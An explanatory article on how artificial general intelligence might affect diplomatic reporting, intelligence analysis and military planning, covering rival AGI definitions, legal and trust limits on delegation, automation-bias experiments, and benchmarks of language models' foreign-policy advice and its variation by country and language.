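# Artificial general intelligence in diplomacy, intelligence analysis and military planning

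## What artificial general intelligence means and which jobs it would touch

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. Cognitive tasks are those done by thinking and communicating, such as reading, estimating, planning, drafting and persuading. Much of statecraft, the way a state pursues its aims abroad, consists of such work. Diplomats report on foreign politics and negotiate the wording of documents. Intelligence analysts judge what other states can do and intend to do. Military staffs plan operations, most of which never take place.

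The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any phase of an operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Gubrud's and lists ten cognitive faculties. These include reasoning, memory and learning, but also social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. Social cognition is especially relevant to diplomacy. Sensing embarrassment in a minister's adviser is a cognitive task, so a system that cannot do it is not AGI, even if it writes well.

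### Rival definitions

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of defence work, define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people do (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). The wording is close to that of OpenAI's founding charter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a more directly financial definition, in an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

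Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than artificial general intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), set a lower bar for the same label. It required a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human, though one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

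Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The jury exclusion applies here too. The definition is nearly the same as that of high-level machine intelligence, yet the survey's 50% forecast date was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording requires only that people could build the machines.

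These tests give different results for an embassy's political officer. *Political Tradecraft* (Reddick and Abercrombie-Winstanley, 2024) describes political officers as career diplomats with three main duties: reporting home, looking after the relationship with the host government and arguing for their own government's policies. Both writers are former US ambassadors, and their example is Taiwan, where Reddick headed the political section of the American Institute, the unofficial US mission. The section began writing about Chen Shui-bian when he became mayor of Taipei in 1994, and continued after he lost that office, because he looked likely to run for president. The cables covered his agenda, the press reaction to it, who might join his administration and his dealings with mainland officials.

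A system that could write the parts of those cables that rest on newspapers and speeches, and do most other paid work in the economy, would meet RAND's definition. It would meet it even if it misread people, for example by taking a politician's polite evasion for a promise, because RAND requires only "most" work and political reporting is a tiny part of any economy. But it would fail the test of "any cognitive task". If it read people as well as the best officer, it would count as AGI, but it would fall short of high-level machine intelligence if it cost more than the officer's salary or could not walk into a reception. With a cheap and capable robot body, it would pass that test too, at least for this job. It might pass even if no politician in Taipei would speak frankly to it, because a preference for confiding in humans looks like the sort of advantage that the jury clause sets aside.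 The political officer's occupation would then count as automatable on the survey's terms, even though the embassy would still need the officer.

Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AGI too vague a threshold for security policy, because abilities arrive unevenly and a system may threaten national security while it still cannot fold clothes. This objection has force, since a foreign ministry gains or loses by what a system can do, whatever the system is called. The broad definition is still useful as a limiting case. If a task would stay with people even when a machine could do all the thinking in it, there must be a reason other than the thinking involved.

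### Superintelligence and the systems in use now

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the gap between AGI and superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI as AI that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than "any task a human can", since the median adult could not draft an arms control treaty. Superintelligence, by their definition, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system that equalled human experts in every field would fall between the two.

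Even without superintelligence, software has advantages that no official has. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy a system along with everything it has learned. If an AGI had the skill of a good desk officer, its operators could run ten thousand copies of it, if their computing budget allowed.

A language model learns from large amounts of text, produces text and can work on many tasks. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without needing a prompt for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes general-purpose AI, which already exists, from AGI, which would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Autonomy and generality are separate properties, so an agent may be able to book flights unsupervised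 but do little else. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, holds that AGI would imply a high degree of autonomy.

As of December 2026, AI's most striking results are in mathematics and software. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI did so in three, when OpenAI's systems proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this result along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, and a 500,000-line program that it translated into another programming language in under two weeks. AI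 also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and drafted the repairs. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so states without a leading laboratory do not wait long for such abilities.

The Singapore Consensus reports that agents are consistently less dependable on real tasks than benchmarks, the field's standard tests, suggest. Embassy work also differs in kind from the tasks where AI has been most impressive, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but no comparable test can show whether a diplomatic cable about a coalition government is right. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, so there is little evidence of how well AI performs in an area diplomats rely on heavily. Whether current systems already amount to AGI is disputed,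 and the answer depends a good deal on the definition.

### What the definition leaves out

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of AGI in 2023, chose not to make real-world deployment a condition of AGI, because legal, ethical and safety concerns can prevent a capable system from being deployed. That choice is sensible for engineers, but much of the problem in statecraft is whether a system that can do a task should be permitted to do it, which the definition leaves out.

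*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does not require a body. It deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The U.S. Department of State's guide for applicants, *Five (5) Foreign Service Officer Career Tracks*, treats it as a myth that political officers sit in their offices reading and writing reports all day. They may spend much of the day out of the office, at local events and in meetings. Video calls can replace some of this contact, but probably not a conversation with an official who distrusts the telephone.

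Diplomatic work also depends on legal authority. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations defines the head of an embassy as the person the sending state assigns to that role, and the sending state must first confirm that the host state accepts that person. Diplomatic staff should in principle have the sending state's nationality, and the host may declare any of them unwelcome at any time without explaining why. It is not obvious how these rules would apply to software. States could amend them or read them generously, but the United Nations' account of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* credits the treaty's success partly to central rules that had been stable for over 200 years, which suggests that any change will come slowly.

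A government must likewise grant access to secrets. A system may reason very well about a rival's missile programme, but it has only published material to work with until an agency connects it to classified files. Agencies restrict those files even among their own cleared staff.

Whether a diplomat or a machine is trusted depends entirely on other people. Reddick and Abercrombie-Winstanley write that a political officer's work starts with a diverse network of sources, and they include empathy among the ways to win those sources' confidence. An official who talks candidly to a diplomat takes a risk on one person's discretion. The same official might still reasonably refuse to confide in a perfectly tactful machine, because they wouldn't know who reads the logs.

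We therefore need to distinguish cognitive tasks from operational tasks, which act on the world, such as meeting a source, delivering a message or ordering a strike. Operational tasks need not be physical. Ordering a strike takes one sentence, but it is operational because people with weapons will act on it. Software already performs some operational tasks, such as delivering a message through an agent with an email account. A machine may be unable to perform others because it lacks a body, which engineers can work on, but often it will need permission that only a government can give or trust that only another person can give.

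Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, also draws on secrecy and state authority to split the concept of AGI in two, calling commercial, public-facing systems "low AGI" and state-grade systems for defence and intelligence "high AGI". The labels come from the study of international relations, where high politics concerns security and survival, and low politics concerns trade and technical matters. Max objects that "dual-use", the existing term for technology with both civilian and military applications, assumes one technology with two uses, when the institution that builds a system shapes the system itself. Commercial developers prioritise scale, work to quarterly results and answer to regulators and the public, while state programmes prioritise robustness and secrecy, have little secure data for training and answer to a chain of command.

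The proposal also implies that techniques will pass from commercial to state programmes through staff who change jobs or through espionage, but that state programmes will not adopt the cooperative habits of commercial engineers. Governments may therefore agree on technical standards while racing in secret. This prediction is probably more useful than the claim about design, which is weaker because Max offers a conceptual scheme but little evidence of how state systems differ. Max also describes high AGI as putting reliability ahead of general capability, in which case some of it would not be AGI.

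### The three professions

A diplomat represents one state to another. Under the Vienna Convention, an embassy represents its state, protects that state's interests and citizens, negotiates, reports on the host country by lawful means and promotes friendly relations. Diplomats write cables, formal notes and treaty texts, mainly for the foreign ministry at home. Reddick and Abercrombie-Winstanley put the average political section at three to six officers plus local staff. The officers work under the ambassador and on instructions from the capital, and they have to argue for policies even when they disagree with them.

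Intelligence analysts write assessments for heads of government, ministers and commanders. In the United States, the best-known product is the President's Daily Brief. Analysts draw on secret and open sources and state how much confidence their judgements deserve. Other people collect most of the secret material by recruiting human sources, intercepting communications or operating satellites. Analysts write under the authority of their agency, and its managers review each paper before it goes out. In the American and British traditions, analysts say what is happening and what may follow, and leave the choice of policy to the reader.

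A military planner, usually an officer on a commander's staff, turns a political aim into courses of action, which are detailed options that state who does what, where, when and with which forces. The staff tests the options against what the enemy might do, compares them and recommends one. The commander chooses, and the staff then writes the plan or order that subordinate units follow. The planner has no command authority. Authority to use force comes from the political leadership. In the United States, it passes from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander.

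## How to judge whether a machine could take over a task

Diplomats, analysts and planners each do many different things in a working week, so it is of little use to ask whether AI could replace any of them outright. It is easier to split the job into steps and ask four questions about each one:

1. Is the step cognitive, or does it act on the world?
2. Can the machine get the information that the step needs?
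3. Can anyone tell a good result from a bad one, and soon enough to matter?
4. Does the law, or another state, require a person to do it?

Suppose a foreign ministry wants another government to vote against a resolution at the United Nations. Someone must look up how that government voted before, estimate how its foreign minister will react, draft talking points, clear them with other departments and deliver the message. A machine can do the first step now, because the voting record is public and anyone can check a summary against it. Estimating the minister's reaction is also cognitive work, but the best evidence may be a remark over dinner that an officer never wrote down. The vote will show whether the estimate was right, though one vote is weak evidence of skill. A reviewer can check the talking points for accuracy more easily than for persuasiveness, which is hard to check. Clearance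 exists so that named officials take responsibility for the text. Delivering the message is operational work, and the receiving government expects a diplomat it has accepted to do it.

AGI could by definition do the thinking in each of these steps, but the remaining obstacles need different remedies. Where information is missing, a ministry can connect the system to its files or make officers write more down. Where nobody can grade the results, the ministry can run trials and keep a record of past estimates. Only a government can change a law that prevents a machine from taking over the task, and if another state insists on meeting a person, that state also has to agree to the change.

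### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Jon Lindsay make the best-known argument that people will stay central. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in *International Security*, they argue that the more armed forces rely on AI, the more their people matter. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, such as hitting a bus by mistake or letting a launcher escape.

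The argument has four premises. AI lowers the price of prediction. When the price of a good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Machines cannot supply the judgement that must accompany prediction. War requires a great deal of judgement because its data are poor and its aims are disputed. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, cites the article's contrasting example, the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks. The trucks have plentiful, predictable data and need little human help unless something blocks the road.

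In an earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. Logistics has good data and clear goals, so machines can largely take it over. Targeting may have a clear goal but poor data, which makes automation dangerous. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but difficult judgements, so they expect people and machines to work together on these tasks. Strategy and command have poor data and difficult judgements, so people have the advantage.

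It is unclear how much of this holds for AGI. The premise about prediction described machine learning, and Goldfarb and Lindsay say that the advances they have in mind were not progress towards AGI. More tasks have since come to count as prediction. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb admits to not having foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. If drafting a treaty clause counts as prediction, the line between prediction and judgement is no longer obvious.

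Cheaper prediction can raise demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter, although *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) finds that this holds only under certain conditions. But more demand for judgement does not necessarily mean more demand for people. If machines could supply judgement as cheaply as prediction, the extra demand would not help the people who used to supply it.

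So the argument depends on the claim that machines cannot judge. In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) defend this claim by arguing that only humans can express how much they value one outcome over another. As a claim about ability, this is false of AGI, which could by definition weigh the worth of an alliance against the risk of a war at least as well as a human adviser. Goldfarb concedes in the interview that a machine with enough data can learn to predict people's judgements, but adds that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, that many goals are implicit, and that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. A human adviser to a new foreign minister faces all these limits too, and Goldfarb agreed that people face the last one when a host raised it.

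The claim is stronger if it is about whose preferences count. Goldfarb's fallback argument is that machines built to serve people will always need people to say what they want. Similarly, Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that AI cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for. An AGI could certainly answer that question and give reasons, but however good its reasoning, it would lack the political standing to commit a country to the answer. Lindsay seems to have been less certain in 2022, asking, according to Georgia Tech, when judgement would be automated and whether parts of it could not be.

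In war, an enemy can hide evidence from everyone, and Goldfarb and Lindsay rightly expect a clever adversary to poison the data or change the problem. These difficulties hamper human staff as well as machines, so they give people no advantage over a system that reasons at least as well from the same evidence. Lindsay also argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI depends on institutions that war may lack. If so, AGI would be less useful in war than in business, but that would not make people better at war than AGI.

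### Being able to judge and being entitled to decide

Governments already separate expertise from the authority to decide. Political officers and planning staffs often know their subject better than the ambassador or commander who makes the decision. A machine would therefore not gain that authority just by being more capable.

In *From prediction to transformation* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect the right to decide to move to wherever judgement is still needed. That is plausible for a company, which can rearrange its own hierarchy, but a foreign ministry cannot reassign the power to sign a treaty in the same way. As an everyday example, Goldfarb says in the interview that self-driving cars are better than human drivers, but that he still drove to work that day, partly because Canadian law requires it.

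Some rules on the use of force already exist. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the United States has national policies to ensure human oversight. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had also endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which urges states to train the people who use such systems or approve their use. Rules like these determine who decides, but not how much of the thinking a machine does beforehand.

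Authority can also shift to a supplier without any change in the rules. Goldfarb points out that a buyer of AI lets the supplier make some of its judgments about what matters. A minister may still sign every paper but see only the options that the supplier's product selects.

Delegation is a harder case. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when leaders can state in advance exactly what to do in which conditions, one human judgement will govern many automated actions, which concentrates power at the top. They expect junior staff to make more of the decisions when leaders cannot do this. AGI might upset this division, because it could apply a general instruction to a case nobody foresaw, as a good subordinate does. The leader would have authorised the instruction but not the particular act, and lawyers and parliaments would have to decide whether that is enough.

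### Why results in foreign policy are hard to grade

A ministry that wants to rely on a machine needs a way to judge its work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, gives three reasons why even human judgements are hard to evaluate: the events are rare, practitioners seldom state how uncertain they are, and the most important judgements are secret. The study also found that the officials' intuitions were overwhelmingly overconfident, so an experienced official's approval is a weak test of a machine's work.

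Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, give three reasons why it is hard to test AI on foreign policy. First, a test needs a fixed set of situations and moves, but negotiators can invent new packages and even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Second, the truth is hard to infer, because states hide and deliberately misstate their preferences, and nobody can observe what a different policy would have produced. Third, success is hard to define, because a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival in office, and choosing among these is partly a political act. Combining these goals into a single test score makes that choice implicitly.

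To see how much evaluation exists, the researchers gathered papers on AI, AI governance and subjects close to statecraft, published between 2018 and April 2026. They screened 79,954 papers by matching terms, mostly in titles and abstracts, then coded the 1,370 most likely candidates and kept twelve. Five of these evaluate AI on statecraft directly, for example in simulated crises or on questions about disputed territory. The other seven use proxies, mainly the strategy games Diplomacy and Civilization. The researchers also checked 500 rejected papers and found none that the screen had wrongly excluded.

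The count of twelve papers in eight years is more informative than the share of about 0.015% that Pozniak and Sania give, since most machine learning papers have no reason to mention foreign policy. They acknowledge that the count covers only public research and that governments or suppliers may hold classified evaluations. Screening titles and abstracts can also miss a relevant test inside a paper about something else. They accept the objections that benchmarks may oversimplify political disagreements and that better tests could improve systems meant for coercion or deception.

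They propose testing models on bounded tasks taken from real work, instead of asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. The table gives their examples. Escalation here means that a conflict becomes more intense or spreads.

| Stage | Task | What the system produces | What evaluators would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors and their constraints | A chart of who wants what, and what limits them | Coverage, sources, marked uncertainty, omissions |
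| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | A risk assessment linked to evidence | Accuracy of stated probabilities, false alarms, resistance to deception, caveats kept |
| Strategy | Generate options | A menu of policies | Trade-offs, legality, non-escalatory alternatives, critics' objections |
| Execution | Review draft language | Flagged clauses, caveats and obligations | Faithful citation, treatment of ambiguity, obligations tracked, referral to a person |
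| Monitoring | Track compliance with an agreement | An assessment and a list of unresolved issues | Sources, consistency over time, treatment of conflicting evidence, referral to a person |

They argue that responsibility should return to an accountable person at each point. They also want evaluators to compare people alone, the system alone and the two together, because a system that does well by itself may still make an office perform worse.

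This is a sensible way to make more of the work gradable, but not all of it, because an accurate chart, a balanced menu of options and a clean draft may together support a foolish policy. Pozniak and Sania seem to accept this limit, since they want each test to state which matters experts must judge and which it should leave unresolved.

### How the human step limits the gain in speed

Suppose a policy paper takes eight hours to research and draft, and officials then take two hours to read and clear it. A machine that does the research and drafting 50 times faster cuts the eight hours to 0.16. The whole job then takes 2.16 hours instead of ten, which is about 4.6 times faster.

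If a paper takes eight hours to draft and two to clear, a machine that drafts 1,000 times faster cuts the total from ten hours to 2.008. A still faster machine would barely help, because clearance would take two hours even if drafting took no time, and the whole job would be only five times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, and however large *s* becomes, the gain stays below 1/(1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.8, so the limit is five.

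If clearance were cut to one hour and drafting were only 50 times faster, the paper would take 1.16 hours, a speedup of about 8.6 times. An office that wants more speed will therefore look at clearance next. AGI could do the cognitive part of clearance, such as checking facts and spotting conflicts with other policies. The rest is an official taking responsibility for the text, which takes a second if the official only signs, but much longer if the official has to understand the paper first.

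The pressure on clearers grows with the number of papers. An officer with 40 hours for research and drafting could once produce five papers a week. With the machine, the officer can produce 250 in the same time, and clearing them would take 500 hours. The office can throw most of them away, hire many more clearers or let the clearers skim. Goldfarb says in the interview that automating one task can make a worker's remaining tasks more valuable. This applies to clearance, but only if the clearers read the papers properly.

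### Automation bias

Skimming is dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden.

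In most rounds, participants answered and then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. In the control rounds, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot have learned when to check it. Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more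 than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

The curve is suggestive, but half of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, which leaves little data at the top of the scale. Looking at an aircraft for seven seconds is also not much like clearing a policy paper, which an official has time to check but may have no obvious way to check.

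Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Training may explain the difference, but the groups also differ in other ways, and the cadets took the survey three years later.

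Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because only about half of the trials included correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count probably includes many people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Ignoring a machine can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

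The most troubling finding for AGI, which Kahn and colleagues take from an earlier review of automation research, is that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gives its users little practice in catching its mistakes. Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can also make decision-makers less likely to use or maintain their own expertise.

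Over-reliance on the system would look fairly ordinary in an office. Officials would approve a 20-page paper four minutes after it arrived. A citation to a non-existent article would pass through three departments because nobody checked it. An analyst would stop calling a contact because the system had flagged nothing that week. Two departments would report that they had independently reached the same view, when both had asked the same model. An official who had cleared a paper recommending sanctions would have to consult the system to explain the recommendation.

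None of this is conclusive, since clearers will also change very little if the drafts are good. A manager can test which explanation is right by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the clearers catch. It may also help to have officials write down their own view before they see the machine's, as the participants in both experiments did, but this lengthens the human step that already limits the gain in speed.

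## Diplomatic reporting, policy advice and drafting

Diplomatic reporting, policy advice and drafting are mostly reading and writing, and foreign ministries already use AI for parts of this work. Suppose a government has promised to join sanctions on a neighbouring state, but a deputy minister's aide tells a foreign embassy's political officer at a dinner that the cabinet now wants to wait. The officer reports this in a cable. At headquarters, the desk officer for that country weighs the options and sends back instructions and a draft joint statement for the two governments to issue.

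### The embassy's report

A political officer has to judge how far to believe an aide's remark by comparing it with ministers' speeches, the local press and earlier cables, and by raising it with other contacts. The officer then writes a cable setting out who said what and how much weight it deserves. The US State Department, with more than 270 posts, averaged 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*.

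The department's main AI tool is StateChat, a chatbot it launched in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and was in use at 98% of American posts, according to CDO Magazine. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reports that it works with technology from Palantir and Microsoft, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's longer version of the story lists its uses as transcribing notes, drafting emails and analysing cables. According to ExecutiveGov, staff may give it sensitive but unclassified material, so they cannot use it for secret cables.

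In the State Department's 2025 user survey, 90% of regular users said StateChat saved them time. The survey was voluntary, with 2,706 usable responses, and time saved is weak evidence that the cables improved. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* notes that the department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI, but that staff still need to understand when to question its answers.

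Britain is also working on AI for diplomacy, including a way to plan negotiation scenarios, according to the WBHM public radio report *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* This shows interest more than daily use, although the same report describes foreign ministries around the world as commonly using AI for routine tasks such as speech-writing.

AGI could read everything public about the sanctions debate, and every earlier cable, before the officer got back from dinner. It might find that the same aide had wrongly predicted a delay two years ago, and suggest what to ask the finance ministry. It would also write the cable at least as well as the officer. Headquarters could then write reports from public sources itself, and the embassy's main contribution would be what people tell its officers in private.

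### Weighing the options

The desk officer might accept the delay, offer help with the cost of sanctions, complain in public or threaten to cut aid. A model can list such options in seconds. Its recommendation is hard to evaluate, but researchers can at least check whether different models recommend the same thing.

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test seven AI models on foreign policy decisions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each ends with two or three possible responses. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, and can either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed land, which holds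 key resources. The researchers swapped country names to turn the scenarios into 66,473 questions.

In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time when the only alternative was no force, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose it about 45% of the time. When a threat of force was available as a middle option, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually chose it. The models differed significantly only on escalation. They largely agreed on cooperation, which each model recommended more than 75% of the time to each of the five countries that the researchers studied most closely. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the models more likely to escalate. All eight models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are of little use to a ministry choosing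 a system now.

The advice also depended on which country was asking. Three of the seven original models recommended force to both the United States and the United Kingdom in more than half of the two-choice scenarios, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Differences in opponents may explain part of the gap. In the border scenario, the United States faces Mexico while Russia faces China, and a model might reasonably recommend force more readily against a weaker neighbour. The pattern held when the researchers kept only scenarios that applied to all five countries, but the opponents in those scenarios may still differ.

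Jensen and colleagues stress that these questions have no answer key, so the benchmark cannot show which model gives the best advice. Restraint can be a mistake. In WBHM's report, Stefan Heumann of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung gives the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, which looked like de-escalation and led to catastrophe. But a ministry that picks a model for its price or its writing may also get one that is ready to recommend force, without anyone there having discussed it.

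A model's rating of a policy can also change depending on who supports it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for sharing reports of cyber incidents. Only the named supporter varied. The table gives the average scores, first when the models returned only a number and then when they also had to give reasons.

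| Model | US | China | Russia | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Chupilkin accepts that a backer's identity can be relevant, since a proposal may fail if nobody trusts its backer. But a score does not show how much the backer's identity affected it. Asking the model for reasons may not reveal this, because doing so drastically changed DeepSeek's scores, and the reasons may not explain the score it would otherwise have given. Each average is based on only 20 runs.

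The desk officer also has to predict how other governments will react. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, tested models on United Nations Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. GPT-4o predicted countries' votes correctly 92% of the time, but 17,020 of the 17,430 votes in the collection were in favour, so a high score is easy to get. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to votes for, votes against and abstentions, GPT-4o scored 68%, Qwen2.5 7B 70% and Mistral 7B 43%, where guessing would score 33%. GPT-4o did best at predicting whether a draft would pass, scoring 82% to Qwen's 58% and Mistral's 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

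GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell to 53% on votes held after its training data ended. A government that has just changed its position presents the same difficulty, because its past record is misleading. Current systems can search the news, but that helps only if someone has reported the change.

There is less evidence about advice from newer models. *EuroExec* (2026) is fairly relevant, although it concerns European executives rather than diplomats. It put 413 questions to six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and found that they fell short of expert judgement. The models had no files, tools or background material, all of which a ministry could supply.

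### Answers that change with the language

Embassies and headquarters often work in different languages, and a model's answer to the same question may depend on the language used. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked 726 questions in 49 languages, using English and the claimants' languages. In one example, a model assigns Ceuta, a Spanish-held city on the African coast, to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The larger of two GPT-3 models gave matching answers across the claimants' languages 63% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guessing.

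The language of a prompt still affects the answers of newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (pro-Russian), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The answers favoured Ukraine in every language, so the language changed only how strongly they did so. The weakest leaning was −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. That might reflect the politics of the available text, but models may also give answers closer to neutral in languages they process poorly.

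The effect of prompt language varies. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) analysed 586 diplomatic statements that models produced in a simulated maritime crisis. Only three of twelve tests for a language effect remained significant after statistical correction, and the effects differed in direction. In one role, Gemini never moved from its stated red lines when prompted in Turkish.

AGI should fix the inconsistency between languages. Li and colleagues point out that a multilingual person would probably give the same answer about a territory in each language, so a system that cannot do so lacks a human ability. But a more capable system might still lean towards recommending force, because two equally able advisers can disagree about that, and it would argue for force more persuasively. It could also argue well for a position it did not favour, so the desk officer could ask it for the best case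 for patience and the best case for pressure, then choose between them.

### Instructions and the draft text

Instructions have to follow current policy, sometimes down to single words. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that in October 2026 the department ordered staff to use President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The order exempted legal language and historical records. The term here is a political label, unrelated to the technical definition. A model trained before the order would use the old wording unless someone told it to use the new term.

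Liang and colleagues also had models write the statements that countries make after Security Council votes. The best were fairly close to the real speeches in meaning, scoring 0.62 out of 1 for similarity, but shared little of their exact wording, scoring 0.21. Two human speechwriters might not share much wording either. Exact wording matters more in a joint statement, where "will join" and "intends to join" are different commitments.

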